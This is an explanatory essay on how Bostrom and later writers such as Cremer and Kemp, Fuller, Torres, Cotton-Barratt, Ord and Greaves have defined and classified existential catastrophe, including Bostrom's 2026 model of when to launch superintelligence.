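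Bostrom imagined a reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone made the same wish, they might choose unwisely and lock in a future that only looked like the best one. He counted this as a serious existential risk in its own right, so he did not take "desirable" to mean whatever people want. He also wrote that an existential catastrophe is not bad by definition. One might be a benefit, for example, if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise have been certain.

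### An eighty-year delay

Bostrom raised a troubling question about desirability for people who are already alive. Most of them very much want to go on living, and many transhumanists want to become posthuman themselves. He noted that someone could therefore argue that much of what makes a posthuman world desirable is having as many of today's people in it as possible. On that view, a transition that came too late for nearly all of them would be a shriek, even if it went perfectly. Bostrom's example was a delay of eighty years. The exceptions would be if there were a breakthrough in extending life, or if cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) were widely used.

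Bostrom added in a footnote that about 150,000 people died every day, and that on this view their deaths were already part of an ongoing and potentially existential disaster. This idea fits badly with the rest of his scheme, in which a worldwide dark age is endurable as long as it ends. He seems to have seen the conflict, because his remark on dark ages refers readers to the section on shrieks. He said the argument raised a "profound axiological problem" (a problem about what has value) and declined to solve it.

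A year later Bostrom worked out what each answer would imply. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts with the standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, no matter who enjoys it. This utilitarian should put safety before speed whenever they conflict, even though every second of delay in settling nearby galaxies forgoes at least ten trillion possible lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so raising the chance of ever settling them by 1 percentage point is worth 1 percent of that time, or more than ten million years of delay. In 2013 Bostrom called even a delay of several million years "brief" on this scale, so a delay of eighty years is far too short to matter.

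The answer changes for someone with a person-affecting view, who counts only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. If nobody now alive could live to enjoy the settlement of space, each person would lose about forty years of life to extinction. Bostrom considered this a very large disaster, but one comparable to poverty or disease. If some people now alive could survive until space is settled, they might gain an enormous amount, but only if the technology came in time. The person-affecting utilitarian would then have to weigh the danger of extinction against the certainty that people will keep dying of old age.

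### Bostrom's 2026 calculation

Bostrom quantified that choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Daily deaths worldwide had risen to about 170,000, and he argued that refusing the operation was not safe.

His simplest model assumes that people have on average 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the launch raises average remaining life when

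(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so that any risk below about 97 percent is worth taking. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, described the conclusion as being that superintelligence is worth pursuing despite a "non-zero chance" of killing the species, which makes it sound much tamer than it is. The threshold depends heavily on the medicine, however. If success added only 20 years to each life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

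The choice need not be between now and never, because safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. In the next model, people die at a yearly rate m₀ (1 in 40) before the launch and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful one. Each year of research cuts the remaining risk from AI by a fraction g. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it removes more risk than it costs in people who die before the benefits arrive. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that the wait should end when the risk has fallen to

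(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g).

The table applies the formula to a superintelligence that would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone if its makers launched it today.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch when the risk falls to | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

In the first row, where research hardly helps, the best choice in the model is to launch at once, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because waiting would only let more people die first. Very fast progress also leads to a short wait, because the research is soon finished. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and progress is fairly slow but still useful.

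In Bostrom's model, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer before launching superintelligence, and so should people who dislike gambling with their lives. They should wait less if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the launch earlier. Bostrom also expected safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then test it. In many versions of the model, the best policy is therefore to hurry to that point and then pause for some months or a few years before full use, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warned that a badly designed pause could drive the work into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban.

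In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that ordinary research will slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people would live to see it, and the wait would lose no more lives than a delay of less than ten years would today. Bostrom doubted that drugs could pass their trials and reach the whole world so quickly. But if AI systems well short of superintelligence can help to defeat ageing, the case for haste becomes much weaker. He had made a similar point in 2002, when he said that life extension would make a delayed transition harmless.

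In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom wrote that the risk in the model can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under the simple model, a launch would then be justified even if it were certain to kill 96 percent of humanity, provided the remaining 4 percent got 1,400 years each, because the average would be 56 years. Few people would accept that bargain on behalf of everyone else. Such averages suit a patient deciding about their own operation, but they are less suited to a decision that a few companies or governments make for eight billion people, most of whom have not agreed to it.

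In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI in present circumstances "abhorrent" and counts Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration. Häggström is 58 and worries more about being killed by AI before 65 than about missing its benefits. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter defends the person-affecting view as one part of a more complicated ethics, or as one party in a "moral parliament" where several theories vote. Bostrom wrote at the top of the paper's forum version that he had also meant to study the question from the impersonal side, with existential risk as the main concern, but had set that work aside and might never do it.

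Bostrom has never withdrawn his 2003 argument that safety should come first for anyone who counts all future people. His 2026 figures leave future people out. A reader who gives them even modest weight will want longer delays than those in his table, because the loss from extinction then includes everyone who might have lived.

### Cremer and Kemp on the techno-utopian approach

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the standard Bostrom chose for judging outcomes has distorted the study of existential risk. They first circulated their paper in 2021, when Cremer worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Kemp worked at a similar centre in Cambridge. In the later version, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the aim of producing the greatest sum of well-being)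 and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future can outweigh almost everything else).

Cremer and Kemp's main example is close to the contented society. For Bostrom, a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for the next billion years, without major technical progress, counts as an existential catastrophe alongside a nuclear war that kills everyone. They suspect most people would find this hard to accept. Their reading of Bostrom is correct on this point. He might reply that two catastrophes need not be equally bad, but Maxipok makes no distinction between them, and in 2013 he called the other kinds of existential catastrophe "of comparable seriousness" to extinction.

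Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the outlook. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent were male and the median age was in the early thirties. The membership survey is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only people who joined the association, and many people who have never heard of transhumanism would be pleased to live longer in good health. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept the outlook's premises, and that an unpopular view may still be true. They object to letting a small and wealthy group define disaster for everybody.

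The definition can affect what governments do. In 2002 Bostrom argued that a nation or coalition should be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused to control a technology capable of destroying the biosphere. His example concerned extinction, and many people who reject his other views might agree with it. But he also classed permanent stagnation as an existential risk, so a government that took the classification literally could use similar reasoning against a religious or ecological movement that threatened to halt progress. Bostrom did not propose this, but Cremer and Kemp fear such harmful responses to existential risk and want the public to have more say in how to respond.

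They propose to study human extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good. That would suit the bangs and the collapses among the crunches, because researchers don't need to agree on the value of posthumanity to estimate the chance that everyone dies. It would not work for the shrieks, which nobody can define without judging what is good. A strict version of the proposal would also exclude a permanent, worldwide tyranny unless it killed a great many people.

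### Fuller's complaint that the idea is too cautious

In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller called Bostrom's concept of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it treats risk as a threat when it could be an opportunity. He was thinking mainly of Bostrom's later work on superintelligence, in which a machine built to collect paper clips consumes the planet, rather than the four categories.

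Fuller prefers the approach of Herman Kahn, the American strategist who wrote calmly during the Cold War about life after a nuclear exchange. Fuller credits planning for the worst with useful results, including the internet, even though the war never came. He also thinks that a disaster which kills many people but not everyone is much more likely than extinction. Bostrom's grid already separates the two if the survivors can recover. Fuller's argument also depends on there being survivors who can learn from the catastrophe and build something better.

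Fuller also accused Bostrom of refusing to consider that a human mind might exist outside the body of *Homo sapiens*. The accusation is wrong about the 2002 paper, in which Bostrom defined extinction in terms of intelligent life in general and discussed uploads at length. In 2013 he wrote that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

Fuller's best point concerns what psychologists call adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want the world they expect to get. After a great technical change, the next generation usually approves of it. The full-time producers in Bostrom's whimper might likewise be content without play or art. People judging the future they live in would approve of almost any future they could adapt to, while people judging it now may condemn changes they would have welcomed with more experience. Bostrom's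 definition of a whimper refers to "the things we value", which favours present values, and he did not explain why those values should decide which futures are good.

### Keeping options open

In 2013 Bostrom offered a defence that begins from uncertainty about what is valuable, rather than from posthumanity or adding up lives. People may be deeply confused about this, and may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. If so, they have reason to preserve, and ideally improve, humanity's ability to recognize what is good and steer towards it. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later "option value". An existential catastrophe destroys it, because afterwards nobody can make the choice, or nobody has the power to carry it out.

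On this account, people should not rule out posthumanity before they understand it, but they need not see it as the goal of history. The assessment of the contented society then depends on whether it can still change its mind. If each generation could develop further and freely decides not to, it has kept its options open, and even the 2002 definition would not make it a crunch, since nothing has "permanently thwarted" humanity's development. If surveillance or indoctrination has made change impossible, the first generation has decided for all the others, and many people who dislike transhumanism could object to that. Cremer and Kemp do not specify which kind of sustainable world they mean, so the defence only partly answers their example.

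This defence answers Fuller more completely. Someone who wants to keep options open can take bold risks when any damage would be recoverable, and has reason for caution only where a mistake would end all further experiments. Bostrom also required that people's values not become corrupted as they gained power, which addresses the worry about adaptation. But telling corruption from improvement takes a value judgement, so the defence leaves the scheme with the problem of deciding what counts as "desirable".

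Bostrom's list of what humanity needs to choose well also includes far greater intelligence, technology and physical resources. Someone who believes that the pursuit of power spoils people's judgement will not see this as a neutral way to keep options open. Some options also exclude others. Once minds that can copy themselves have spread, it may be impossible to return to a world without them, whereas later generations can lift a reversible ban on making them. Bostrom's defence therefore supports a cautious, reversible delay at least as well as it supports progress. This is hard to reconcile with his 2026 calculation, although he could answer that the 170,000 people who die each day lose all their options for good.

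The defence is weakest for people who fear futures worse than extinction. They might see no harm in letting humanity survive for now, hoping that descendants who found life terrible could choose to end it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they should not count on this. A world where people can reflect calmly, agree with one another and act on moral reasons is unlikely to be full of suffering. The worst worlds would be ruled by cruel or indifferent people, or by machines with goals of their own, who would have no wish to stop. A commenter adds that even thoughtful people may choose badly, since many approve of harsh punishment or would accept great suffering for greater happiness elsewhere.

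The post quotes the researcher Lukas Gloor, who accepts that option value is still some reason to prevent extinction, because careful descendants would know more than people do now and would still have some dangers left to reduce. But he thinks most future suffering would come from events that slip out of control rather than from considered decisions. The post recommends that people spend some of their effort on making the future better if humanity survives, not that they welcome extinction.

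## How did Bostrom revise the scheme in 2013?

In the 2013 article that contains the argument for keeping options open, Bostrom also replaced bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four new categories: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Most of the old scenarios fit clearly into one of these, but a few ended up in a very different category, including the superintelligence that kills everyone.

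### Steps between the two schemes

Bostrom was already using the 2002 names more loosely by January 2006, when he wrote about existential risk in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?* (Bostrom 2006) for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine. He kept the 2002 definition but used only "bang" and "whimper", which now meant little more than sudden and gradual. One of his gradual endings, a totalitarian world government that bans the use of technology to enhance people, would have been a crunch in the 2002 scheme.

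Two years later, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) collected chapters by 25 experts on dangers including nuclear war, biological weapons, totalitarianism and AI. The book's subject was wider than existential risk, since it included disasters that could devastate the whole world without threatening the species. The editors also enlarged the 2002 grid of scope and intensity.

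*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), which Bostrom had circulated as a draft in 2007, divided possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. These categories depend only on what happens to humanity's level of technology, so a wonderful posthuman world and a dreadful one fall into the same category. Bostrom admitted that his definition of a posthuman condition was vague and arbitrary. It also made the plateau hard to distinguish from posthumanity. A regime might need mind control or total surveillance to stop progress forever, and he wondered whether a society under such control would already be posthuman.

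Bostrom had drafted the new classification by 2011. In *The concept of existential risk* (Bostrom, 2011), he announced an "improved classification scheme", a phrase he also used in the abstract of another draft from that year, *Existential risk prevention as the most important task for humanity*. The journal *Global Policy* published the second draft in 2013, with "most important task" in the title changed to "global priority".

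### A larger grid

Ageing counts as global and terminal in the 2002 grid because it kills everyone, but it does not end the species. In *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) suspects that this problem led the editors of the 2008 book to add a row for harms that affect future generations. Bostrom then added another row and renamed a column.

| | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Personal, local, global | Personal, local, global, trans-generational | Personal, local, global, trans-generational, pan-generational |
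| Severity | Endurable, terminal | Imperceptible, endurable, terminal | Imperceptible, endurable, crushing |
| Existential risks | Global and terminal | Trans-generational and terminal | Pan-generational and crushing |

In 2008 "trans-generational" covered every generation that could ever exist. In 2013 Bostrom used it for harms that last for many generations, and "pan-generational" for those that affect all or almost all future ones. A thousand-year dark age is trans-generational, while a permanent one is pan-generational. He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing" but kept its 2008 meaning of death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. The new word suits the category because people can survive some of these harms.

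Torres objects that the personal, local and global rows describe how many people a harm reaches at one time, while the other rows describe how long it lasts. The grid therefore has no place for a personal harm that is also trans-generational, such as a survivable genetic mutation that someone passes to all their descendants. Torres would measure space and time separately. The 2013 version has the same fault, and ageing still fits badly. If nobody ever cures it, ageing will kill the members of every future generation, which on a literal reading makes it pan-generational and crushing.

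### Technological maturity

In the new classes, Bostrom measured success by technological maturity instead of posthumanity. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. He expected such a civilization to be able to settle space with self-copying probes, alter human biology, emulate brains and build superintelligent minds. In note 14 of the article, he wrote that a civilization qualifies even without doing these things if it could easily and quickly develop the technologies whenever it chose.

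This standard settles some cases that the old one left unclear. If progress stops forever in a society whose members live to 150, nobody has to decide whether they are posthuman, because they are plainly far below the feasible maximum. "Technological arrest" also makes more sense, because people who have gone as far as is feasible have reached maturity, however modest that limit is, and so have not missed anything.

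But the 2013 standard is much higher. Suppose our descendants live for 10,000 years each and settle the solar system, then permanently lose the ability to go further. Under the 2002 definitions they would be posthuman, and their future would be a shriek only if it fell drastically short of what was desirable. Under the 2013 definitions they would have stagnated, however good their lives were.

Bostrom defended the aim of reaching maturity by comparing humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for a long time and coast through space for even longer, but if it hovers, it will crash when its fuel runs out. He therefore thought that people should look for a sustainable trajectory rather than a way to make the present state last. The comparison assumes that humanity has no safe place to land, which an admirer of the contented, low-technology society would dispute.

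Bostrom did not conclude that humanity should develop technology as fast as possible. He compared making discoveries to drawing balls from an urn, in which a "black ball" is an easy way to cause enormous harm that nobody can defend against. A civilization that drew one before it had learned to coordinate might not survive. But he conceded in a note that monitoring the world's population closely enough to prevent this could itself lead to permanent tyranny.

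### The four new classes

**Human extinction** means that humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity. As in 2002, Bostrom used "humanity" to mean intelligent life from Earth. He now suggested that "intelligent" could mean capable of language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He considered whether another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years before the Sun makes the Earth too hot to live on. He thought this far from certain, and less likely if the disaster also killed the great apes. A new species might also lack the qualities that people have reason to value.

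In **permanent stagnation**, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. This can happen in three ways:

- In an unrecovered collapse, people lose much of their technology and never regain it. Bostrom expected civilization to recover eventually even from a worldwide nuclear war, so he thought that anyone who proposes this scenario has to explain why recovery would fail.
- In plateauing, progress levels off far below the maximum, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks it.
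- In recurrent collapse, civilization keeps falling and rising again.

Recurrent collapse was not on the 2002 list, and Bostrom doubted that it could go on for long. To continue, its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every civilization that reached a certain level but too weak to kill everyone, and later civilizations would have to fail to learn from earlier ones. If each cycle had a 10 percent chance (an invented figure) of being the last, because humanity either died out or reached maturity, the chance that the cycles were still going would be 12 percent after twenty cycles and 0.5 percent after fifty. Bostrom added that if long series of cycles were common, it would be odd for people today to find themselves in the first cycle.

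In a **flawed realization**, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". The flaw is dismal if it allows only a small part of the possible value, and irremediable if nobody can feasibly correct it later. Bostrom called the realization unconsummated if humanity never puts its technology to good use, and ephemeral if things go well at first but are bound to decline. For instance, humanity might split into factions as it reached maturity and miss its last chance to form a singleton. War, competition among machine minds or a race to colonize space could then gradually destroy what it had achieved.

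A poor start does not by itself make a realization flawed. Bostrom pointed out that a newly mature civilization would have one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings, and would need billions of years to gather even 1 percent of the resources within its reach. Most of the value would therefore come much later, so how efficiently the civilization eventually uses those resources matters far more than how well its first generations live.

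In **subsequent ruination**, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but something later destroys them. Bostrom thought the main danger might be hostile aliens, or the people running the simulation if we live in one. Otherwise he expected the risk to be low, because by then humanity would have colonies on many worlds, fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. He saw no practical need to worry about this class now, since people today can affect it only by helping humanity reach maturity in good condition. It does affect how much that help is worth. If ruin followed half the time, preventing any of the other three disasters would be worth only half as much.

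### Where the old entries went

In 2013 Bostrom mentioned many of the scenarios from his 2002 list, but he did not go through the list again. In the table, "stated" means he linked the scenario, or something very close to it, to the new class. "Inferred" means the placement follows from his definitions.

| 2002 entry | 2002 category | 2013 class | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of nanotechnology, deliberate or accidental | Bang | Human extinction | Inferred |
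| Nuclear holocaust | Bang | Human extinction if nobody survives | Inferred |
| | | Unrecovered collapse if survivors never rebuild | Stated |
| Shutdown of our simulation | Bang | Human extinction if it comes before maturity | Inferred |
| | | Subsequent ruination if it comes after | Stated |
| Badly programmed superintelligence | Bang | Flawed realization if the machine is technologically mature, otherwise human extinction | Inferred |
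| Engineered biological agent, physics disaster, natural disease, runaway warming | Bang | Human extinction | Inferred |
| Asteroid or comet impact | Bang | Human extinction | Stated |
| Resource depletion or ecological destruction | Crunch | Unrecovered collapse | Stated |
| Misguided world government or other static society | Crunch | Plateauing | Stated |
| "Dysgenic" pressures | Crunch | Unrecovered collapse | Stated |
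| Technological arrest | Crunch | Plateauing, if people could feasibly have gone further | Inferred |
| Takeover by a transcending upload | Shriek | Flawed realization | Inferred |
| Flawed superintelligence | Shriek | Flawed realization | Inferred |
| Repressive totalitarian regime | Shriek | Permanent stagnation or flawed realization | Stated |
| Evolution erodes our potential or core values | Whimper | Ephemeral realization | Stated |
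| Destruction by an extraterrestrial civilization | Whimper | Subsequent ruination | Stated |
| Something unforeseen (one in each category) | All four | Whichever class fits the outcome | Inferred |

Bostrom mostly kept the crunches together and the shrieks together, but he split the whimpers. Evolutionary decline now counts as a flawed realization because it results from how humanity reaches maturity, even if the damage takes millions of years to appear. An alien conquest does not result from this, so it counts as a subsequent ruination.

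The new classes of permanent stagnation and human extinction overlap. A humanity that never reaches maturity will probably die out when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, if not before, so nearly every permanent stagnation also fits the literal definition of human extinction. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that a series of collapses would end in extinction. By "survives" he must have meant surviving for a very long time, but he did not say how long.

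### What Bostrom changed, and why

Bostrom no longer required extinction to be sudden, since its speed makes no difference to what humanity loses in the end. A population that shrinks by 1 percent a year until nobody is left fell outside all four of the old categories, but it clearly counts as human extinction in the new scheme.

He also changed the general definition. In 2009 he limited the potential at stake to "desirable" development, and in 2013 he specified that the extinction had to be "premature". Without that word the definition would include the death of a civilization that had flourished until the universe ran out of usable energy. In 2002 he had made an exception for that case, but now he could call it an existential success.

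In 2013 Bostrom separated the question of whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe from the question of whether it is bad. A premature extinction now counts even if it is not bad, whereas in 2002 a voluntary extinction for good reasons would not have counted. A follower of Schopenhauer and an optimist can now agree that an outcome is an extinction while disagreeing about whether to regret it.

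Bostrom also pointed out that human extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive definitions, while flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a judgement about value. He compared existential risk to the concept of democracy. People can tell that a black hole is not a democracy without a theory of politics, but they may have to take a stand on what matters before they can classify a borderline government.

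This only partly answers Cremer and Kemp. People who don't share Bostrom's values can now agree that their sustainable society never reaches technological maturity, but whether that makes it an existential catastrophe is still a question of value. The descriptive definition also covers more cases than the general one, which requires a drastic loss of potential. If humanity levelled off at half the feasible maximum, it might achieve half of what it could have, yet its future would still count as permanent stagnation.

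### A superintelligence that outlives its makers

In 2002 it was unclear whether a superintelligence that killed everyone would count as a survivor. Bostrom largely settled this in note 14 of the 2013 article, where he wrote that a sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines "would already count as technologically mature". A machine that can rebuild the solar system can also develop science and technology, so it counts as intelligent life from Earth. Humanity, in his broad sense, has therefore reached maturity rather than gone extinct, and if the machine uses all its resources for a pointless calculation, the outcome is a flawed realization. He did not discuss this case, and someone might object that a single machine is not a civilization, but his definitions seem to imply this result.

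The classification depends on what the machine can do by itself. Suppose an AI system helps to design a virus that kills everyone, then stops working because nobody is left to run the power stations. This counts as human extinction, because no intelligent life remains and nobody has reached technological maturity. If the system could have kept itself going and developed every feasible technology, the catastrophe would belong to a different class, even with the same number of human deaths.

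The label "human extinction" can therefore mislead. Someone who added up only the risks in that class would leave out a superintelligence that kills every human and survives. That outcome belongs to a different class, which requires a value judgement, so whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on what the machine does next.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, gave an example in which the destruction of humanity would not count as an existential catastrophe. Suppose the first mind upload is a copy of a religious extremist, and its many copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, then colonize the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and fulfilled its potential, so by Bostrom's definition no existential catastrophe has occurred. Torres was discussing the earlier definition, but the same conclusion follows from the 2013 wording.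 Bostrom could still condemn the killing on other grounds, because he wrote that there are moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe.

### A rich world with nobody in it

In Bostrom's own example of a flawed realization by machines, machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence without any killing or mistaken goal, but its makers have built it without consciousness. The future might then be rich and capable, yet "in a relevant sense uninhabited", with nobody there to enjoy the wealth. In milder versions, the machines have less experience or much less happiness than they could have had, or they are happy but lack something else that the best futures would contain.

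Such a failure could be hard to notice. People who believed the machines were conscious might willingly hand the world over to them, or have themselves uploaded, and the economy would keep growing. To know that something had gone wrong, an observer would need to answer a factual question, whether the machines have experiences, and a question of value, whether a world without experience can be worth something.

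Bostrom thought that people could treat such a future as a risk without answering the question about values. He extended his 2002 rule, that a risk depends on what people know at the time, to doubts about what is good. Even if people know exactly what will happen, it counts as an existential risk if they reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. On one way of weighing moral uncertainty, someone who is certain that the machines will have no experiences, and 40 percent sure that a world without experience is worthless, should take that future about as seriously as a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Bostrom left open exactly how to weigh such uncertainty.

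### From 25 percent to 10 to 20 percent

In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent. In 2013 he wrote that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for this century were fairly typical among people who had studied the question. These figures do not measure the same thing, so the difference between them does not show that he had become more hopeful or that the world had become safer.

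The figures cover different periods. Bostrom confirmed in 2009 that his 25 percent had "no time limit", whereas the later range covers only the period to the end of the century. A constant annual risk can produce both figures. A risk of 0.1 percent a year gives about a 9.5 percent chance of disaster over a hundred years and about 26 percent over three hundred.

The sources also differ, since the 25 percent was Bostrom's own minimum and the range summarized what other people thought. To support the range, he cited an informal poll that he and his colleague Anders Sandberg had reported in 2008. The respondents were mainly academic experts on various global risks, and their median estimate was a 19 percent chance that the human species would go extinct before the end of the century. He warned that they might not represent experts in general. He also cited the Stern Review, a 2006 report for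 the British government on the economics of climate change. It assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year in deciding how much weight to give future generations, but this was an input to an economic model rather than a finding about how likely extinction is.

Both figures are for extinction alone, while the 25 percent also included stagnant and badly governed worlds. The poll also doesn't match the 2013 class of the same name, because it was about the human species. A respondent could have included a takeover by machines that kill everyone and survive, which Bostrom's definitions seem to place among the flawed realizations.

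## How have later writers defined existential catastrophe?

Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 definitions both require the loss of potential to be permanent. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, who both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, used two imaginary dictatorships to argue that the word "permanent" causes problems.

In the first case, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and watches everyone so closely that nobody can rebel. Thousands of years later, ash from a supervolcano stops farming for decades, and everyone dies. If only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe happens at the eruption. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that most of the damage came earlier, because once the regime was secure, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. Bostrom's definition fits their view, since the takeover permanently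 destroyed humanity's potential.

In the second case, humanity has a slight chance of escaping the regime. If the takeover does not count as an existential catastrophe, the term excludes the kind of event that people should try hardest to prevent. But if it does count, and humanity later escapes and recovers, the loss was not permanent. Torres made a similar complaint the same year, that a civilization crippled for billions of years would not have suffered an existential catastrophe if it eventually recovered.

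### Losing most of the expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord traced the problem to treating potential as something humanity either has or lacks. They proposed instead defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. "Value" means whatever people care about, so the definition does not settle moral disputes, and the expected value is meant to be calculated with objective probabilities.

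An example with invented numbers makes the difference clear. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth 2, and humanity has a 5 percent chance of escaping. The takeover reduces expected value from 100 to

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 2 = 6.9,

a loss of 93 percent. If the regime later closes off the last way of escape, expected value falls from 6.9 to 2, a further loss of 71 percent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would say that two existential catastrophes have occurred. The second is small by the standard of the original future, since it removes less than 5 of the first 100 points. But the people living under the regime can no longer prevent the first, and the second takes most of what they have left.

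The required fraction is a matter of choice. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a survey published in *The Monist* in 2024, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) suggests 90 percent but thinks 50 percent would also be reasonable. In the example, both events count at a threshold of 50 percent, but only the takeover counts at 90.

If humanity does escape, expected value rises from 6.9 to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale, and called the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life on Earth may have been one, and getting past any step as improbable as Hanson's Great Filter would be another. They noted that under Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe, because he compared the future with the best humanity could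 reach. They found it more natural to use "catastrophe" only for things that happen. For example, a planet where life never starts has missed a eucatastrophe, but it is odd to say that it has suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

Greaves asks whether the concept of existential hope adds anything to that of existential risk, and her answer depends on how likely success already is. Suppose a good outcome, such as settling space, is worth 100, and missing it leaves humanity with a future worth 20.

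| Chance of success | Expected value now | Change if it succeeds | Change if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24 | Up 317% | Down 17% |
| 50% | 60 | Up 67% | Down 67% |
| 95% | 96 | Up 4% | Down 79% |

In the middle row, raising the chance of success both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. In the bottom row, success is close to the status quo, so only failure would be a dramatic change. In the top row, only success would be a dramatic change. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought that people who try to make the world well prepared for whatever comes are already pursuing existential hope. Greaves finds that connection obscure, since preparing for future dangers looks like ordinary risk reduction.

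### Ord's tree of bad futures

Five years later Ord left expected value out of his main definition. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, a book for general readers, defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He sorted such catastrophes by what humanity becomes stuck with:

- **Extinction** leaves a world without humans.
- **Unrecoverable collapse** leaves humans without civilization, and with no way to rebuild it.
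- **Unrecoverable dystopia** leaves civilization intact but in a terrible form, with little or no value.

Ord divided dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, according to the entry on the subject at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. In an undesired dystopia, nobody does. Bostrom's evolutionary whimper, which competition brings about without anyone choosing it, would fit here. In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a desired dystopia, most people want it. Ord's examples include a world that adopts one fundamentalist religion forever, a world that never recognizes some serious injustice, and a world whose people hand it over to machines that cannot feel.

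Unlike Bostrom in 2013, Ord does not use technological maturity to divide the classes, so a future that came before maturity can share a class with one that came after it. For example, a static world government and a selfish upload with godlike technology are both enforced dystopias. This makes Ord's tree easier to use, because nobody has to estimate the limits of technology before classifying a tyranny. But the tree does not show when the disaster happened or what could have prevented it.

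A contented, low-technology society could still count as an existential catastrophe. Ord wrote that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, anything that locks in that state would qualify, including an irrevocable decision to give up technical progress. He compared this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who may not suffer at the time but whose prospects are ruined. Cremer and Kemp would presumably reply that the comparison assumes what it should prove, since everyone knows what an educated adult is like but nobody knows what a fulfilled humanity would be like.

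### What an undefined "potential" buys

Ord chose not to say exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post by the research group Convergence Analysis, collects his remarks on this. He also left the threshold vague, saying only that the greater part of the potential must be gone and very little remain. Because he allowed for "some remote chance of recovery", the second dictatorship would count as a catastrophe.

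The vagueness has advantages. The definition is six words long, and a reader can accept it without knowing what expected value is or agreeing with Ord about ethics. It also reached an audience outside philosophy. The Future of Humanity Institute announced that the United Nations' 2020 Human Development Report included a seven-page piece by Ord on protecting humanity's long-term potential.

But Ord's definition is little help with intermediate cases. If the chance of escape from the regime is 30 percent instead of 5, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 31.4. Someone using the expected-value definition can calculate the loss as 69 percent and argue about whether that is enough. Under Ord's wording, it is unclear what to measure, because a 30 percent chance of a splendid future could be either a remote chance of recovery or a substantial part of humanity's potential.

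Ord made clear that a catastrophe need not be sudden or visible. He dated it to the point of no return rather than to the final harm. If greenhouse gases emitted this century made it unavoidable that humans would go extinct several centuries later, he would place the existential catastrophe in this century. This dating is useful for prevention, because the people alive at the end could do nothing to stop it.

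### Judging before or after the event

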